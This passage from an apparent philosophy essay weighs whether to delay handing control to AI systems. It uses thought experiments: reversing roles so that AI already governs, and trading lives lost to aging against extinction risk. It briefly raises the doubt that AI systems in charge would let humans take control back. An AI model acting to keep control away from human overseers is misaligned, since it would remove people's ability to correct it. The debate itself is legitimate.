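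We can ask someone who opposes postponing a hand-over by ten years whether she would prefer it ten years earlier. If not, she has to explain why competition between companies has produced roughly the best date. Bostrom can answer this because he would speed up the early stages of AI development in many of his scenarios. Advocates of delay should face the same question about when the delay ends. If they would always prefer another ten years, whatever people had learned, they are defending permanent refusal.

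#### Swapping the roles

Another way to look for bias is to imagine that AI systems are already in charge. There is again a 60 percent chance that they will govern well in the long run. Humans can take control now, but if they do, they can never give it back. If they wait, they will find out what the systems are like and can still take over if the systems are bad.

Taking control immediately is worth 40, and waiting is worth 76, so someone who cares about learning before an irreversible choice should leave the AI systems in charge for now. If she would rather have humans take over at once, her caution about a hand-over comes from something other than the value of learning. She may value human control for its own sake, which is coherent, or she may doubt that the systems would let humans take over later. That doubt is reasonable, because the case for waiting assumes that they would.

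Suppose doctors had already cured aging, and a safety program could reduce the risk of human extinction by 8 percentage points, but only if everyone gave up the cure for ten years. About 600 million people would die as a result, slightly fewer than the program would save on average. Someone who supports a delay today based on the same figures should therefore apparently support the program.

Many people would hesitate to support the program. Those who still support the delay may simply be used to death from old age, or they may think that taking a treatment away from people is worse than failing to provide it sooner. That distinction is serious, and Bostrom and Ord leave such moral constraints aside. But it also counts against launching a dangerous system to save the people now dying.
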